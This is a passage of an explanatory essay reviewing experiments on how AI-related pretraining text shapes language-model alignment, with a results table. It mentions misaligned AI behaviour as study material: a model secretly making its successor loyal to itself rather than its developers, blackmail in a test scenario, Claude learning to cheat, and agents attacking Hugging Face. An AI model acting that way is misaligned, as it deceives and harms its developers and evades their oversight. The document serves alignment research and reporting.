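In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch, changing only what the training text said about AI. They trained one model on ordinary internet text. For another, they removed nearly all discussion of AI, along with passages about sinister fictional machines such as HAL. For two more, they added millions of invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1 per cent of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems misbehave when the stakes are high, and in the other's they behave well. The invented documents included research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film plots.

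The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They drew some of the situations from *AI 2027*. In one of these, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's values instead of the developers'.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, situations from a textbook | First set again, after post-training |
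|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook situations, which the invented documents did not cover. The bad examples made little difference, since 45 and 51 per cent are both close to the 50 per cent that random choice would give. After post-training, the model that had seen extra bad examples did better than the one with ordinary text, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train away when a model has a clear representation of it. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate rose to between 67 and 74 per cent, and it was still about 42 per cent after post-training.

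These results are better evidence about text in general than about fiction, because the filter removed factual discussion of AI along with the stories. Tice and colleagues also tested fiction by itself. They rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind and dependable AI, giving Huckleberry Finn an AI companion, for example, and also trained a model on nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character with an unfamiliar name. Both approaches did much worse than direct descriptions of AI behaving well. The researchers suggest this is because novels consist mostly of scenery and plot, and because a small model may not be able to apply a novel's lesson to a question about deceiving its developers. Anthropic's stories may have done better because they explained the AI's reasoning at length, or because Anthropic's models were more capable.

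OpenAI tried to repeat the main result on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini, and mostly failed, as it reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). After ordinary pretraining, it trained one model on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and compared them with a model that got neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and programming, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations, the good and bad documents usually had similar effects, and on one test the model trained on the bad documents behaved better. When the models carried out tasks on their own, they showed no significant difference on average.

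One of the exceptions was a version of the blackmail test, where the model trained on good documents behaved better. This agrees with Anthropic's result. The blackmail scenario is unusually like a story, with a secret, a threat and a deadline, so it may be one of the tests where stories matter most. OpenAI used only one collection of documents and added it late, and says that other kinds of text, or more text, might still work.

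The AI Futures Project has an interest in this question because critics have told it that publishing *AI 2027* could help bring about the events it describes. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does, and will matter more as companies spend more on it. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude became more likely to cheat after training on false reports that Claude often cheats. Simple further training removed most of the effect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this view fairly well, because some of their training had rewarded similar behaviour. But the blackmail test shows that later training can override what a model picked up from stories only in the kinds of situation that the training covers. This limits the argument, because a machine with real political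 power would be in a situation that nobody had been able to reproduce in training.

The project is more convincing when it says its own scenario makes up a tiny part of the training text. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, extra documents about misaligned AI, as long as roughly 40,000 novels, moved the result by six percentage points when spread through the whole of training. One more thriller about a machine that wins an election will have almost no effect. Novelists do not need to stop writing such books, because the companies decide what goes into the training text and when. They can leave the books out or add better examples near the end of training.
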